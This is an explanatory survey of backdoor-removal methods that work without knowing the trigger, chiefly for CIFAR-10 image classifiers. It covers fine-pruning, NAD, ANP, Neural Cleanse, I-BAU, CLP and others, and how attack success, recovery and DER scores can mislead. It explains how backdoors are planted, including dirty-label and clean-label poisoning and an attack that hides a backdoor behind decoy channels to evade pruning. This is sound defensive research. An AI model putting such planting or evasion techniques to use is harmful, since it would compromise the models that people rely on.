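# Comparing backdoor-removal methods that do not know the trigger: clean data, matched attacks and success metrics

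## Backdoors, triggers and removal without knowledge of the trigger

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, a small pattern of pixels or a particular phrase. On other inputs the model works as its owner expects. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were among the first to demonstrate the attack on neural networks. They imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on images the customer has held back. A backdoored network passes that check. One of their backdoored networks classified ordinary American road signs almost as well as an honestly trained network (89.3% against 90.0%), but it classified 90% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck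 a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Backdoor removal is the attempt to erase such behaviour from a finished model while keeping the model useful. The person doing the removal usually does not know what the trigger is, or whether there is one.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Much of the research uses image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes such as frog, ship and bird. Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify any image with a certain mark as "bird", the target class. The attacker picks some training images at random, overwrites a 3×3 block of pixels in one corner of each with a fixed black-and-white pattern, and changes their labels to "bird". The victim then trains a network in the ordinary way on the full dataset,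 including the altered images. The trained network still classifies an ordinary image of a ship correctly, but it classifies a ship with the pattern in its corner as a bird.

The pattern covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels, and it works because of the false labels. When a picture of a frog is labelled "bird", only the patch supports that label, and the same patch appears on every other mislabelled image. Training also tends to adjust a network most strongly on the examples it gets wrong, so a few such images can have a large effect. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with such a patch and found that 75 altered images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough to install the backdoor.

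A backdoor can leave visible traces inside the network. In a network for handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that seemed only to recognise the trigger. Their road-sign networks had no such filters, but groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. Several removal methods rely on the hope that the backdoor has its own neurons, which can be cut out without touching the rest of the network.

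The share of the training set that the attacker altered is the poisoning ratio. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define it as

α = (poisoned examples) / (poisoned examples + clean examples).

With 5,000 stamped images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, α is 10%, but papers calculate the ratio differently. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, which gives 11.1% for the same dataset. Gu and colleagues added stamped copies to the training set and kept the originals, so 5,000 copies would make up 9.1% of the enlarged set. Some papers give the ratio within one class, which for CIFAR-10 is ten times the ratio for the whole training set, because 6% of the bird images is only 0.6% of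 all the images.

### Kinds of attack

The attack just described is a dirty-label attack, because the altered images carry wrong labels. A person who looks at the training set may notice these errors, such as a frog labelled as a bird. Tsipras and colleagues tried a crude check on a training set with 100 poisoned images. They trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted examples and used it to rank the whole training set by how badly each image fitted its label. About 20 of the 300 worst-fitting images were poisoned.

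In a clean-label attack, the altered images keep labels that look correct. Stamping the patch on ordinary bird images works poorly because the network can learn to recognise birds without it. Even with a quarter of the target class stamped, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes. Tsipras and colleagues first distorted the bird images slightly, so that a person still saw a bird but the image was hard for a network to classify without relying on the patch. With 75 such images, the attack exceeded 50% success for half of the classes.

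Triggers also differ in form. The common ones are these:

- A patch replaces a small block of pixels and leaves the rest of the image alone, as in BadNets.
- A blended trigger mixes a faint second picture into the image. Each affected pixel becomes λv + (1 − λ)x, where x is the original pixel, v is the trigger's pixel, and λ sets how strongly the trigger shows.
- A warping trigger, as in the attack WaNet, bends the image slightly. It moves pixels about and adds no pattern.
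- An input-specific trigger is different for every image, and in some attacks the trigger made for one image does not work on another.

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, also describe semantic triggers, which are natural features such as a pair of glasses. Their survey shows that a trigger's form matters to a defender because many tools that reconstruct triggers do well against a patch that is identical on every image but struggle when the trigger changes with the input.

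An attack's name does not fully specify the attack. The original BadNets experiments used handwritten digits and road signs, so "BadNets on CIFAR-10" is always an adaptation. In *BaDExpert* (2023), a paper on detecting triggered inputs, it means a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner of 0.3% of the training images. In *SCALE-UP* (2023), another detection paper, it means a 4×4 square of random pixels on enough images to raise attack success to at least 99%.

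The victim's training recipe also affects how well an attack works. When Tsipras and colleagues trained with random flips and small crops, a routine way to improve accuracy, their one-corner clean-label trigger became nearly useless. Copying the pattern into all four corners restored the attack and made it stronger than before.

### What the defender has and lacks

Dunnett and colleagues distinguish two threat models, data poisoning, in which the attacker can alter only the training set, and outsourced training, in which the attacker runs the whole training process and may use any procedure. BadNets and blended attacks need access only to the training set, while WaNet and the main input-specific attacks were designed for outsourced training. Clean-label attacks make most sense under data poisoning, where somebody other than the attacker assigns or checks the labels, because an attacker who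 trains the model does not need to fool a labeller.

Removal starts with the finished model. Usually, the defender can change the model's weights and has a small set of clean examples from a trusted source, but does not know the trigger or the target class and has no poisoned data. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that, unless the victim collected the training data, the attacker is very unlikely to reveal a triggered input before using it. The defender may also be short of computing power and expertise, which is often why they outsourced the training.

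Without a triggered input, a defender cannot measure attack success, and so cannot tell directly whether a removal method has worked or when to stop. Published results come from researchers who planted the backdoor and can therefore measure attack success. This advantage is important when a method has settings to choose, because the researchers could choose them using measurements that a defender would not have.

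The defender also cannot be certain that a backdoor exists. Guo and colleagues describe a "preemptive" strategy, in which the defender processes every suspect model whether or not it has a backdoor. They add that the change should then be minor, so that the model's performance does not drop. Gao and colleagues consider this strategy cumbersome, because most models are probably harmless and the procedure can substantially reduce accuracy.

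### Two meanings of "blind"

The term "blind backdoor removal" comes from the review by Gao and colleagues, who used it for one of four classes of defence. Two of the others inspect data or models for signs of a backdoor, either before deployment or while the model runs. The fourth, "post backdoor removal", repairs a model after an inspection has found something. A method is blind in this sense if it skips the inspection and does not first distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, or triggered inputs from clean ones.

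The definition concerned the order of work and did not limit what information the defender could have. The class therefore included filters that clean each input without changing the model, and even RAB, a training procedure that assumes access to the poisoned data.

Current work more often calls a method blind if the defender does not know the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), for instance, proposes a way to remove an "unknown" backdoor from a language model. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to answer properly when that trigger appears. The method relies on the two backdoors sharing internal mechanisms, so that unlearning the known one also weakens the unknown one.

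Methods that reconstruct a trigger before repairing the model fit partly under each of the two senses. Neural Cleanse, the best-known example, searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign any image to a given class, and repeats the search for every class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the method treats that change as the trigger and the class as the target, and the defender can then retrain the model to ignore the trigger. Because the method decides whether the model has a backdoor before repairing it, Gao and colleagues placed the repair step under post backdoor removal. But the defender works out the trigger using only the model and some clean images. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, lists Neural Cleanse in the same family as methods that only fine-tune the model, meaning that they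 train it a little further.

A reconstructed trigger can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a worst case on CIFAR-10 in which the real trigger, a 3×3 black-and-white pattern, still worked about half the time after the repair. Knowing that a model has a backdoor, and roughly what triggers it, does not guarantee a better result than working without that knowledge.

From here on, "blind removal" has the wider meaning of changing a suspect model to erase a possible backdoor without being given the trigger, the target class or poisoned examples. The table shows how both meanings apply to four of the methods in the 2020 review.

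| Method | What it does | Class in Gao and colleagues | Blind removal in the wider sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Cuts neurons that clean images hardly activate, then fine-tunes | Blind removal | Yes |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger, then retrains the model to ignore it | Model inspection, then post backdoor removal | Yes |
| Februus | Finds and paints over suspicious regions of each input | Blind removal | No, the model stays as it was |
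| RAB | Trains many models on noisy copies of the poisoned data and takes a vote | Blind removal | No, it uses poisoned data |

Input cleaning is still an active, separate field of research. The defence in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) requires no clean examples and no assumptions about the trigger's type, shape or location, but it repairs the input image and leaves the backdoor in the model's weights.

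### Why two good results may not compare

Two papers may each report that a blind removal method brings attack success on BadNets close to zero, but they may have tested under different conditions. One team may have had 500 clean images and the other 5,000. The patches, poisoning ratios and networks may also have differed, and one team may have picked its settings by looking at triggered test images. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, checked six papers behind well-known removal methods and the score that ranks them: three used 5% clean data, one used 1%, one used 10%, and one did not give the size. They also found that fine-tuning against BadNets on CIFAR-10 left attack success at 1.5% in BackdoorBench's framework and cleared the backdoor from all eleven models. With the same fine-tuning settings in their own set-up, which had a closely related network and half the poisoning ratio, it left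 37% and cleared one model of eight. A reader who saw only the two scores might think they came from a good method and a bad one. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defence and found significant inconsistencies in their experimental set-ups, metrics and assumptions about the attacker.

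## How the main removal methods use clean data

A backdoored model already classifies clean examples well, so ordinary training on them does little to change the parts of the network that carry the backdoor. Blind removal methods differ mainly in how they solve this problem. The solution a method uses affects how much clean data it needs and what else the defender must have.

In the formulas, L is the average cross-entropy on the clean examples, a measure of error that is small when the model gives high probability to the correct labels. The weights are w, the biases are b, and θ is all of them together.

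### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

In fine-tuning, the defender minimises only L, so the learning rate and the number of steps control how far the model moves. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks on 500 clean images. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered attack success for a blended trigger from 47% to 10%, but it also doubled the average loss of clean accuracy over six attacks, from 3.5 to 7.0 percentage points. A fine-tuning baseline is therefore hard to interpret when a paper doesn't report the learning rate.

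Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg explained in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) why fine-tuning can fail. In the networks they studied, the backdoor relied on neurons that output zero on clean inputs. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if at least one training example activates it, so fine-tuning on clean data leaves those neurons unchanged. On a speech recogniser, fine-tuning lowered attack success only from 77% to 44%.

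Data augmentation may help fine-tuning on clean data remove a backdoor. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found in *Neural Attention Distillation* that fine-tuning did moderately well against all six of their attacks. They suggest that random cropping may have helped, because it pads images with black borders that can resemble a black-and-white trigger. If so, the augmented clean images activated some of the backdoor neurons.

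Fine-pruning starts by removing dormant neurons. In a convolutional network, this usually means removing channels, each of which is the output of a single filter. The defender runs the clean examples through the model, records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer, and removes channels one at a time, starting with the least active. After each removal, the defender checks accuracy on clean validation data and stops when it falls below a chosen threshold. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network to recover the lost accuracy.

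In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, attack success dropped sharply only after they had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure attack success, so they have to use the fall in clean accuracy to decide when to stop. Liu and colleagues let clean accuracy fall by about 4% in their pruning tests.

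They also designed an attack against pruning. The attacker first trains a clean network, prunes its dormant channels and trains the backdoor into the remaining channels. The attacker then puts the pruned channels back as decoys, with lower biases so that they stay dormant. A defender who prunes the network then removes only the decoys. Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can still remove this backdoor, because it uses neurons that clean images also activate. Their results suggest that this explanation is incomplete, because on the speech recogniser fine-tuning alone left attack success at 52%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning brought it to zero.

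How well fine-pruning works also depends on the shape of the network. It did poorly in Li and colleagues' experiments, which used a narrow network with few channels in its last convolutional layer. They suspect that the same channels served both clean images and the backdoor, so pruning could not remove the backdoor without also harming performance on clean images.

The method uses clean data to rank the channels, decide when to stop pruning and fine-tune the model. In the version that Dunnett and colleagues describe, the defender sets aside some of the clean data for validation before pruning begins, so a budget of 500 images leaves fewer than 500 for the other steps.

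### Learning from a fine-tuned copy

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on the clean examples. This copy becomes the "teacher", and its weights then stay fixed. The defender then trains the original suspect model, the "student", on the same examples to classify them correctly and to imitate the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image a layer responds most strongly.

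To make such a map, Li and colleagues square a layer's activations and add them up over all its channels:

A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

where Fᵢ is the activation of channel i at each position in the image. The student then minimises

L + β · Σₗ ‖ A(Tₗ)/‖A(Tₗ)‖₂ − A(Sₗ)/‖A(Sₗ)‖₂ ‖₂

where Tₗ and Sₗ are the activations of the teacher and the student after the l-th group of layers, and the second term is an average over the clean examples. Dividing each map by its own size means that only its pattern matters. The setting β controls how strongly the student must follow the teacher.

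The teacher is a weak point because fine-tuning may not have removed its backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues raise this concern and cite later work in which fine-tuning alone was ineffective. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning at least weakens the response to the trigger, and that summing squared activations combines an effect that may be spread across many channels. They also argue that backdoor neurons can receive a training signal through the attention map even when clean images do not activate them. This can be true only if the neurons are at least slightly active, because the gradient of a squared activation is zero when the activation is zero.

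Better support comes from an experiment that replaced the teacher with a network trained from scratch on the clean examples, which had no backdoor to pass on. Average attack success still fell by more than 80%, although clean accuracy also dropped because the new teacher was a poor classifier.

Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, which a defender who does not know the attack could not do. They suggest that a defender could instead raise β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. When they trained the student for 20 epochs (passes over the data), it began to overfit to the partly cleaned teacher, so they recommend stopping once validation accuracy no longer improves. Under these rules, a defender has to use the same small set of clean data to train the teacher and the student, choose β and decide when to stop.

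BCU, another distillation method, uses the suspect model as the teacher. The defender makes a copy, replaces a share of the weights in each layer with random values, and trains the copy on clean images to reproduce the suspect model's output probabilities. The defender hopes the copy will learn only the clean task this way. Dunnett and colleagues point out that BCU requires no labels and that the images can come from a different dataset.

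### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses clean examples to find neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes. The defender multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing each δ and ξ between −ε and ε to maximize the error on clean images. Wu and Wang tried this on one clean and two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. At the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one and assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, although no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang think this happens because increasing a dormant neuron's weights or bias can activate it without the trigger.

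To turn this into a removal method, the defender gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and solves

min over m of [ α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

where ⊙ multiplies all the weights of a neuron by that neuron's value. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation within the budget. Here α is a trade-off weight and not the poisoning ratio. The defender alternates between updating the perturbations and updating the masks, then prunes every neuron whose mask has fallen below a threshold. The remaining weights keep their original values, with no fine-tuning afterwards.

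Wu and Wang used α = 0.2, ε = 0.4 and a threshold of 0.2. They attribute the method's success with 500 clean images to the small number of values it learns. ResNet-18, a common network for this kind of work, has 4,810 neurons but about 11 million weights.

A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel's output to a standard range, which can cancel a change to the weights before it. In networks with such layers, Wu and Wang therefore perturb and mask the layers' scale and shift settings instead.

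A more thorough search for perturbations can make ANP stronger or weaker, depending on the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.1, going from one search step to ten cut the attack success remaining for a blended trigger from 65% to 1%. With a budget of 0.4, the same change raised it from under 1% to 31%. Wu and Wang explain that many harmless neurons also look sensitive under a large budget, so the method can no longer pick out the ones that carry the backdoor.

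Two methods related to ANP also learn masks. Adversarial weight masking, which Dunnett and colleagues call both AWM and AWN, looks for a damaging change to the input images instead of the weights, and does not round the mask values to 0 or 1. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) first trains the network to misclassify the clean examples, on the theory that this destroys the clean task but spares the backdoor. It then learns masks that restore clean accuracy, and prunes the original network where the mask values are low.

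FT-SAM, which stands for fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation, perturbs weights as ANP does but changes them instead of pruning. As Dunnett and colleagues report, its authors found that ordinary fine-tuning hardly altered the size of the weights, and that neurons with larger weights tended to respond more to the trigger. They concluded that the model was stuck in a solution that still contained the backdoor. Their method solves

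min over θ of max over ξ of L(θ + ξ), subject to ‖T⁻¹ξ‖₂ ≤ ε

where T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. This constraint lets larger weights receive larger perturbations. At each step the defender finds the perturbation that most increases the error on clean examples, and updates the model to reduce the error at that perturbed point. The budget ε controls the strength. Dunnett and colleagues note that the budget limits each step and not the whole run, so the weights can still end up far from where they started.

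### Searching for something that acts like the trigger

Other methods use clean images as a background on which to search for a substitute trigger. Neural Cleanse does this one class at a time. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m over the pixels, which turn an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each candidate class t, the defender solves

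min over m, Δ of ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images, where f is the model, ℓ is the cross-entropy for a single image and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The first term pushes the images into class t, and the second keeps the trigger small. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images ended up in class t.

The defender then compares the mask sizes across classes. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is unusually small. On CIFAR-10, this test compares only ten mask sizes. The defender repairs a model only if a class is flagged, so the cut-off determines whether any removal takes place.

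The defender can prune the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger instead of retraining a flagged model. Dunnett and colleagues, unlike Wu and colleagues, treat Neural Cleanse as a pruning method, so anyone comparing methods needs to state which repair they used. Either repair may start from a reconstruction much smaller than the real trigger. On one face-recognition model, the reconstructed mask had a size of 171, while the real trigger covered 576 pixels.

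Neural Cleanse can also be slow. The full search took 5.2 hours on a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes. Running the full search only on the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others cut this to 1.3 hours. Wang and colleagues used the training images for their searches, which far outnumber the few hundred images that later methods often assume, but they report similar detection results with test images.

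I-BAU drops both the search over classes and the outlier test. It looks for one perturbation δ that causes errors on all the clean images together, and trains the model to resist it:

min over θ of max over δ of (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ; θ)), subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

where the xᵢ are the n clean images and the yᵢ their correct labels. The defender alternates between the two parts. The budget ε limits how large a trigger the perturbation can imitate, and a single pattern is a less obvious stand-in for a trigger that warps the image or changes with the input.

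Dunnett and colleagues report that simple alternation proved unstable, because the search for δ often stopped short of the best answer. I-BAU therefore takes into account that the worst perturbation will itself change when the weights change. Writing L_δ for the error on the perturbed images, it updates the model with the gradient

∇_θ L_δ + (∇δ)ᵀ ∇_δ L_δ

where ∇δ describes how the chosen perturbation responds to a change in the weights. If the search had found an exact maximum inside the budget, ∇_δ L_δ would be zero and the extra term would vanish. Estimating ∇δ requires second derivatives, and Dunnett and colleagues warn that the added complexity may lead to overfitting on a small clean set.

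Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) searches for a separate perturbation for each image. Small, carefully chosen changes can fool almost any image classifier, even one with no backdoor, so many of these perturbations may be unrelated to the trigger. SAU therefore keeps a frozen copy of the original suspect model and looks for perturbations that lead both the copy and the current model to the same wrong class. The SAU paper considers such shared errors more typical of triggers than of ordinary adversarial examples. The defender then trains the current model to classify clean images correctly and to lower the probability it gives to the shared wrong class. The limit on the perturbation and the weights on the loss terms control the strength of the unlearning.

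Two other methods in large comparisons, NPD and MM-BD, leave the suspect model's weights unchanged. NPD inserts a layer with one adjustable value per channel and trains only that layer, using perturbed images as substitute triggers. It estimates the target class for each image, by default using the class with the model's second-highest score. MM-BD learns an upper limit for each channel's activation, on the theory that triggers work by causing unusually large activations.

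### Pruning without any data

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) inspects the weights alone. A Lipschitz constant is the most that a function's output can change for each unit of change in its input. If a small trigger has a large effect, then some channels should be able to respond very strongly to small changes. CLP arranges the weights of each filter as a matrix and uses its largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any input, as an estimate of the channel's limit. The defender prunes a channel if this value exceeds

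mean + λ · standard deviation

where both statistics come from the channels of the same layer. A lower λ prunes more.

The researchers who proposed CLP tested the idea by defining the trigger-activated change (TAC), the average difference in a channel's activation when the real trigger is added to clean images. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure TAC, but researchers can use it to check whether a method finds the right channels. Dunnett and colleagues report that CLP's estimate correlates strongly with TAC, but also that most channels responded to the trigger to some degree and did not fall into two separate groups. CLP is therefore likely to remove some useful channels or leave some of the backdoor in place, wherever the defender sets the cut-off.

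CLP needs no data to prune, but it still requires a choice of λ. A defender who tries several values and keeps the one with the best clean accuracy has used clean data.

BNP applies the same cut-off rule to a different measurement. Batch-normalisation layers store the average and spread of activations from training, which included the poisoned images. BNP compares these stored values with those that clean images produce, and prunes the channels where they differ most. It needs clean images, but not their labels, and a network with batch-normalisation layers.

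### Recent methods that work near the output

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, try to estimate TAC from clean data. They work in the latent representation, the list of numbers that enters the final classification layer, where the effects of earlier layers come together. For each class k, they find the smallest single shift s that would move every clean example into that class:

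min over s of ½‖s‖₂², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)ᵀ(x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every clean example i and every other class j

where x̂ᵢ is the latent representation of example i, and wₖ and wⱼ are the final-layer weights for classes k and j. This resembles the search in Neural Cleanse, but the final layer is linear, so a standard solver can find the exact minimum. If one class needs a much smaller shift than the others, the defender treats it as the target class p. The defender then fine-tunes the model by minimising

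L + β · (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, softmax(Wᵀ(x̂ᵢ + sₚ) + b))

so that it gives the correct label even after the shift sₚ. W and b are the weights and biases of the final layer, and softmax turns its outputs into probabilities. The setting β balances removal against clean accuracy.

The method assumes that a trigger causes only a small latent change. A network can magnify small differences in an image, so even a small trigger could violate this assumption, but Iwahana and colleagues found that their shifts closely matched the true TAC on CIFAR-10. They assume that the defender has 5% of the training data, and they change both β and the cut-off for spotting the target class between datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the smallest shift in a clean model was 2.45 standard deviations below the average. The CIFAR-10 cut-off of 2.0 would have flagged that clean model, and they used 3.5 instead.

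*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) introduces ULRL, a method that looks for the backdoor in the final layer. ULRL first trains the model to get the clean examples wrong until its accuracy is close to chance. The defender then identifies the output neurons that changed unusually much, restores the original model, gives those neurons new random weights and retrains them. A penalty pushes the new weights to point in the opposite direction from the old ones. The cut-off for an unusual change determines how many neurons the defender resets. On CIFAR-10, the final layer has only ten neurons, one for each class. An earlier method, feature shift tuning (FST), resets the whole final layer and retrains the entire network with a similar penalty.

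### Which methods belong in one comparison

The table lists what each method requires. "Labelled" means the defender must know the correct labels of the clean examples. ABL, MESA and BAERASER rely on poisoned data or on knowledge of the attack.

| Method | Clean examples | Requires batch-normalisation layers? | Second model | Poisoned data | Known target or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled | No | No | No | No |
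| Fine-pruning | Labelled | No | No | No | No |
| NAD | Labelled | No | Fine-tuned copy of the suspect model | No | No |
| ANP | Labelled | No, but masks them where present | No | No | No |
| Neural Cleanse | Labelled | No | No | No | No, estimates both |
| I-BAU | Labelled | No | No | No | No |
| FT-SAM | Labelled | No | No | No | No |
| SAU | Labelled | No | Frozen copy of the suspect model | No | No |
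| Latent-shift method of Iwahana and colleagues | Labelled | No | No | No | No, estimates the target |
| ULRL | Labelled | No | No | No | No |
| BNP | Unlabelled | Yes | No | No | No |
| CLP | None | No | No | No | No |
| BCU | Unlabelled, possibly from another dataset | No | Partly reset copy of the suspect model | No | No |
| ABL | None | No | No | The poisoned training set | No |
| MESA | Labelled | No | Trigger generator | No | Target, trigger position and rough size |
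| BAERASER | Labelled | No | Trigger generator | No | Target, trigger position and rough size |

The methods from fine-tuning to ULRL can be compared with each other because each starts with a trained model and a set of labelled clean examples. NAD and SAU also use extra models, but the defender makes these from the suspect model, so they require no other inputs. The extra models add computing time, but it also varies among methods without them. On a ResNet-18, Wu and Wang measured 94 seconds for fine-tuning and 242 seconds for ANP over the same number of training steps.

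The comparison can include CLP and BNP because they need less than the others. With fixed settings, CLP gives the same result however many clean images the defender has, so it is a useful reference point when data are scarce. BNP can be included only if the victim models have batch-normalisation layers. BCU is harder to compare because its result depends on which outside images the defender chooses. Dunnett and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because, they said, a fair test would require several outside datasets and too much computing time.

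Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) trains a new model on the poisoned training set and uses the training loss to pick out suspicious examples. A defender who has only the finished model therefore cannot use it.

MESA and BAERASER repair a finished model by training a generator to imitate the attacker's trigger, then using its output to make the model unlearn the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues excluded both methods because the generator requires the target class and the trigger's position and rough size. Li and colleagues compared NAD with MESA and found that MESA worked well against BadNets but did far worse than NAD against a clean-label attack. The clean-label result counts in NAD's favour because NAD had less information about the attack. If MESA had done better, the result would have been hard to interpret, since its extra information could have been the reason.

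## What the scores measure

Most comparisons of removal methods rely on two percentages, attack success rate and clean accuracy. Many papers also combine them into a single score, which makes ranking easier but can rank a ruined model above an untreated one.

### Attack success, clean accuracy and recovery accuracy

A researcher who planted the backdoor can test a repaired model on the same images twice, first as they are and then with the trigger added. Clean accuracy is the share of the unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. For the triggered test, the researcher leaves out every image that already belongs to the target class and adds the trigger to the rest. The attack success rate is then

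ASR = (triggered images assigned to the target class) / (all triggered images)

Recovery accuracy uses the same triggered images and their true labels:

RA = (triggered images assigned to their true class) / (all triggered images)

None of the triggered images truly belongs to the target class, so no prediction can count towards both scores, and ASR + RA cannot exceed 1. The remainder, 1 − ASR − RA, is the share that the model assigns to some other wrong class.

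Papers use different names for the same scores. Clean accuracy appears as ACC, C-Acc, CA and CDA, and recovery accuracy as RA, R-Acc or robust accuracy. Many papers also omit either attack success rate or clean accuracy. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences were reported with an attack success rate, but only 48% and 39% with clean accuracy. The survey includes methods that only detect backdoors, which may have no accuracy loss to report, so the share reported with clean accuracy could be higher among removal methods alone.

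Leaving images of the target class out of the attack success rate matters most when a repair has worked. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model has 93% accuracy, the target class is "bird", and the trigger has no effect. The test set has 1,000 images of each class, and the model labels about 930 of the real birds as birds. It also mislabels about 630 of the other 9,000 images, about 70 of them as "bird" if the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. Counting all 10,000 images therefore gives about 1,000 "birds" and an attack success rate of 10%, even though the model has no backdoor. Without the real birds, the rate is 70 out of 9,000, or 0.8%.

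The same mistake barely changes the score of a working backdoor, which goes from 99% to about 99.1%. Two papers that treat the target class differently can therefore report similar attack success before backdoor removal but different attack success afterwards. The error shrinks as the number of classes grows, since a harmless model with 100 classes would show an apparent attack success of about 1%.

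Even when calculated correctly, a clean model's attack success rate is rarely zero. Xu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with at most ten altered images, too few to install most backdoors. The models they accepted as clean controls had attack success rates between 0.6% and 4.5%. A rate of 2% after a repair may therefore be ordinary misclassification. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which presents a new attack, allows for this by testing a backdoored model and a matching clean one on the same triggered images. The backdoor accounts for the difference between their attack success rates.

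### Why recovery accuracy is needed

Suppose that, after a repair, the BadNets road-sign network classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a warning sign instead of a speed-limit sign. Attack success has fallen to zero because the network no longer outputs the attacker's chosen label, but a car that relies on the network still does not stop. Only recovery accuracy distinguishes this repair from one that restores the correct label.

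Dunnett and colleagues found that, of the papers proposing the methods they surveyed, only SAU's had measured recovery. Recovery is hard to achieve without triggered images to train on.

Wu and colleagues measured how far the sum of ASR and RA fell below 1 across many pairs of attacks and defences. The shortfall increased with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 through GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes) and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues think that recovering the correct label is harder when there are more labels. Some of the shortfall must be ordinary error, because a normally trained network of the kind they used misclassifies 42% of clean Tiny ImageNet images. But ordinary error cannot explain why the shortfall was larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, because the same kind of network classifies 98% of clean GTSRB images correctly and only 94% of clean CIFAR-10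 images.

A large or strong trigger can also make an image harder for any model to recognise. The fairest upper limit for recovery is therefore the accuracy of a never-poisoned model on the same triggered images, which is usually below 100%.

### Scores that combine the basic ones

The defense effectiveness rating (DER) first appeared in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), the paper that proposed FT-SAM. Let ASR, ACC and RA be the victim's scores, written as fractions, and ASR′, ACC′ and RA′ the scores after the repair. Then

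DER = [ max(0, ASR − ASR′) − max(0, ACC − ACC′) + 1 ] / 2

The first term is the fall in attack success and the second is the fall in clean accuracy. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 keeps the result between 0 and 1. BackdoorBench uses DER and adds a counterpart based on recovery, the robust improvement rate (RIR):

RIR = [ max(0, RA′ − RA) − max(0, ACC − ACC′) + 1 ] / 2

Dunnett and colleagues do not combine attack success with accuracy. They report ASR as it is, next to two ratios, the accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) and the recovery difference ratio (RDR):

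ARR = (ACC − ACC′) / ACC

RDR = (ACC − RA′) / ACC

For both ratios, 0 is ideal and higher values are worse. RDR compares recovery with the victim's clean accuracy before the repair, because the repair may lower clean accuracy.

Suppose the victim has 99% attack success and 91% clean accuracy, which leaves its recovery accuracy at 1% at most. If the defender does nothing, both differences in DER are zero:

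DER = (0 − 0 + 1) / 2 = 0.50

A good repair brings attack success down to 1% and clean accuracy to 89%:

DER = (0.98 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.98

Now suppose a failed repair leaves a network that calls every image a ship. Its clean accuracy is 10%, and its attack success is 0% because it never answers "bird":

DER = (0.99 − 0.81 + 1) / 2 = 0.59

On this score, the useless network does better than the unrepaired victim model. The table gives all four scores for these cases and for two other repairs. All the figures are invented.

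| Model after the repair | ASR′ | ACC′ | RA′ | DER | RIR | ARR | RDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched victim | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.99 |
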